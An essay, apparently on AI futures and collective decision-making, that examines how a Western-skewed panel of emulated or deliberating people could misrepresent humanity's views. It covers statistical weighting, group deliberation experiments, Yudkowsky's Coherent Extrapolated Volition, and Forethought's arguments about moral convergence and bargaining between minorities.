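In a straight vote the loss hardly matters, since a 10% minority would have been outvoted anyway. It matters more if the members are supposed to persuade one another, because the missing person might have changed the minds of the other nineteen members with an unfamiliar argument. The calculation also holds only if the organisers draw people at random within each group, which they can't do if everyone who objects to copying refuses to be copied.

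The formula also applies to views that only Westerners hold, so a representative panel could miss some of those. A view shared by 10% of Westerners and no one else would be absent from a representative panel of twenty about 79% of the time. Organisers who cared mainly about hearing every argument might therefore give small groups more seats than their share of the population, and correct for the imbalance when the panel votes.

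### Counting the outsiders more heavily

Pollsters would weight the votes of a skewed panel. Suppose 96 of a panel's 100 members are Westerners. For the four non-Westerners to make up 88% of the result, each of their votes must count 22 times and each Western vote one-eighth of a time, so one non-Western vote counts as much as 176 Western votes.

The price is precision. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares:

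$$\frac{100^2}{4 \times 22^2 + 96 \times 0.125^2} \approx 5.2$$

After weighting, the hundred-member panel gives about as precise an answer as five people chosen at random. UK Biobank's volunteers were much less skewed, and weighting still cut the effective sample size to 32% of the original. But that study started with half a million people.

With so few outsiders, weighting may make the panel less accurate. On the policy with 55% and 40% support, the unweighted panel is biased by 12.6 percentage points and typically misses humanity's figure by about 14 once chance is included. The weighted panel is unbiased, but it typically misses by about 22 because it depends almost entirely on four people. For attitudes measured in standard deviations, full weighting would improve this panel's accuracy only if the gap were larger than about 0.5. Partial weighting does better. With a gap of 0.5, giving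 the four outsiders 45% of the total influence reduces the typical error from about 0.43 to 0.32, but the organisers would already need to know roughly how big the gap was to choose that percentage.

All of this assumes that the four outsiders resemble the people they stand for. They might be English-speaking academics who live in California. If 50% of people like them support the policy, instead of 40%, the weighted result will average 50.6%, which is still a majority in favour of something that humanity opposes. Weighting also multiplies the influence of whatever is unusual about these four people.

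Emulation allows an unusual version of this remedy. The project could run 176 copies of each of the four outsiders, which would give 704 outsiders and 96 Westerners, exactly the right proportions. The copies could argue at length and perhaps develop different interests, so a view held by one of the original four would no longer be easy to ignore. But because the copies would all start from the same four childhoods, the project would learn little more from them about what the rest of humanity thinks than it would from the original four.

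Weighting works much better when the skew is moderate. If a hundred-member panel has fifty outsiders, weighting leaves an effective size of 63. But going from four outsiders to fifty means replacing 46 Westerners, and organisers who can do that could probably have recruited a representative panel.

### Whether reflection would close the gap

Everyone might reach the same conclusions after thinking for long enough. Reflection would then shrink the gap in the formula to zero, and any skew in the panel would be harmless. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed something stronger, that a global dictator would work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it. If they are right, a panel of one person would be enough.

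Even if the two groups partly converged, the panel could still reach a different conclusion from humanity as a whole. Suppose each group moves a quarter of the way towards the other's view of the policy, halving the gap between them. Support becomes 51.25% among Westerners and 43.75% among everyone else. Humanity still opposes the policy, with about 45% in favour, while the skewed panel still narrowly approves it, with 51%.

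#### Agreement inside one panel

Members of a panel can also come to agree with one another without reaching the answer that other people would have reached. If each member keeps moving towards the panel's average until they all hold the same view, the panel settles where its average started, 0.42 standard deviations away from humanity's. A representative panel that deliberated in the same way would also become unanimous, but on a different view. Showing that reflection makes starting points irrelevant would require running at least two panels with different members and comparing their conclusions.

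In a small experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from Boulder, a liberal city, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. People from conservative Colorado Springs did the same separately. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

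Groups with mixed views and more support have become less divided. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought together a random sample of about 500 American voters for a long weekend, with briefing materials and trained moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. This is consistent with the Colorado results, because those groups consisted of people who already leaned the same way. A panel that is 96% Western is more like the Colorado groups, at least on questions where Westerners lean the same way.

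Both experiments took place in one country and lasted hours or days. The Global Assembly of 2021 is closer to what a panel would need. Its organisers used a lottery to pick 100 people from around the world, who deliberated online about climate change through interpreters and agreed on a declaration. But there was only one assembly, so nobody knows whether a different hundred people, or a hundred Californians, would have written the same thing.

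#### What coherent extrapolated volition assumes

People who expect convergence sometimes cite *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that cohered. This is a kind of long reflection done by prediction instead of by a panel.

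Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes will agree. He considers it quite unlikely that there is a single grand moral theory to find, and he uses the term "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes remain unpredictable. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as explaining that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, not that their wishes will cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a world where people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should keep them alive and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

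The proposal also doesn't support a narrow panel. Yudkowsky imagines asking advice from programmers whose values he finds appalling, terrorists who want their religion to rule the world. He couldn't persuade them to extrapolate only people like him, any more than they could persuade him to extrapolate only their fellow believers, so the one piece of advice each side could give the other is to include everybody. Arbital describes extrapolating only your friends as being a jerk. If Yudkowsky had been confident that all starting points led to the same end, he could have proposed extrapolating one person, which would have been much less work for the AI.

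A panel could adopt Yudkowsky's rule and act only where its members broadly agree. This is a sensible precaution, but skew weakens it. Suppose 90% of Westerners and 50% of everyone else come to favour some irreversible step. Humanity is almost evenly divided, with 54.8% in favour, but support on the skewed panel is 88.4%, which the panel could mistake for a human consensus. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop an action than to start one, and wanted a strong preference held by 10% of people to have a chance of blocking a weak one held by 60%. That protects minorities only if the process includes them, and the twenty-member panel had a 62% chance of including nobody who objected to copying minds.

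Extrapolating further might not help. A commenter under the forum post *CEV* argues that extrapolating people into who they wish they were would make them disagree more, because their ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. Another commenter suggests finding what humanity agrees on first and extrapolating from that. *SIAI CV critique* objects to computing any final answer in advance and prefers an AI that keeps interacting with humanity. A panel could do something similar by reporting to living people every few subjective decades, though at ten thousand times human speed they would get a report every day or so.

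#### The case against convergence

Forethought's essay sets out the fullest argument that reflection wouldn't lead people to agree. It accepts that better thinking would remove the many moral disagreements that rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning. But much of today's agreement is about goods such as health and wealth, which are useful to almost everyone whatever they ultimately value. For example, people who want the most pleasure and people who want to satisfy the most preferences both favour curing malaria, but they would disagree once diseases were gone and they had to decide what kinds of lives to create. Social pressure also makes people seem to agree more than they would if they could think and speak freely.

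Liberal values might have spread because the countries that industrialised first happened to hold them, so their spread also does not show that thinking leads everyone to them. The essay suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. A Western panel that ended up with Western values would be tempted to conclude that it had converged on the truth.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles in slightly different directions they could be very far apart. If people's views move in random directions, each group's average stays the same while the views within it spread out. If that spread tripled, the gap of 0.5 would shrink to 0.17 of the new standard deviation and the 96% panel's shift to 0.14, no more than the chance variation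 expected in the average of fifty randomly chosen people. Skew would matter less, but only because any two panels of fifty would reach noticeably different conclusions, however fairly the organisers had chosen them.

According to the essay, if moral questions have answers that don't depend on us, people might well discover them, but the answers could be so strange that few would want to act on them. The essay also argues that if moral truth depends on what each person would want after reflection, there is little reason to expect people to agree. They would have to settle which experiences are best, how to trade one good against another and how much to trust their first intuitions, and different starting points would lead to different choices.

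This is a convincing argument against expecting perfect agreement. That is enough for the essay, because in its view only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. But a panel might need much less agreement. If it only had to decide whether to allow some irreversible step, its members could all vote no even if they never agreed on the best kind of experience. The argument leaves open whether reflection would reduce disagreement on such coarser questions enough to make skew harmless.

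"Convergence and Compromise" places more hope in bargains between people with different values than in their values converging. In its example, most people want the Milky Way to become a pleasant place by ordinary standards, and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep this galaxy and the minority could take the others, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The paper suggests that even a small minority might be able to make such bargains, and considers groups as small as one person in a million. But a minority needs someone present to bargain for it. A panel of fifty will contain almost none of humanity's one-in-a-million minorities, and a panel that is 96% Western will often lack much larger ones, so whoever divides up the universe would have no reason to offer them anything.
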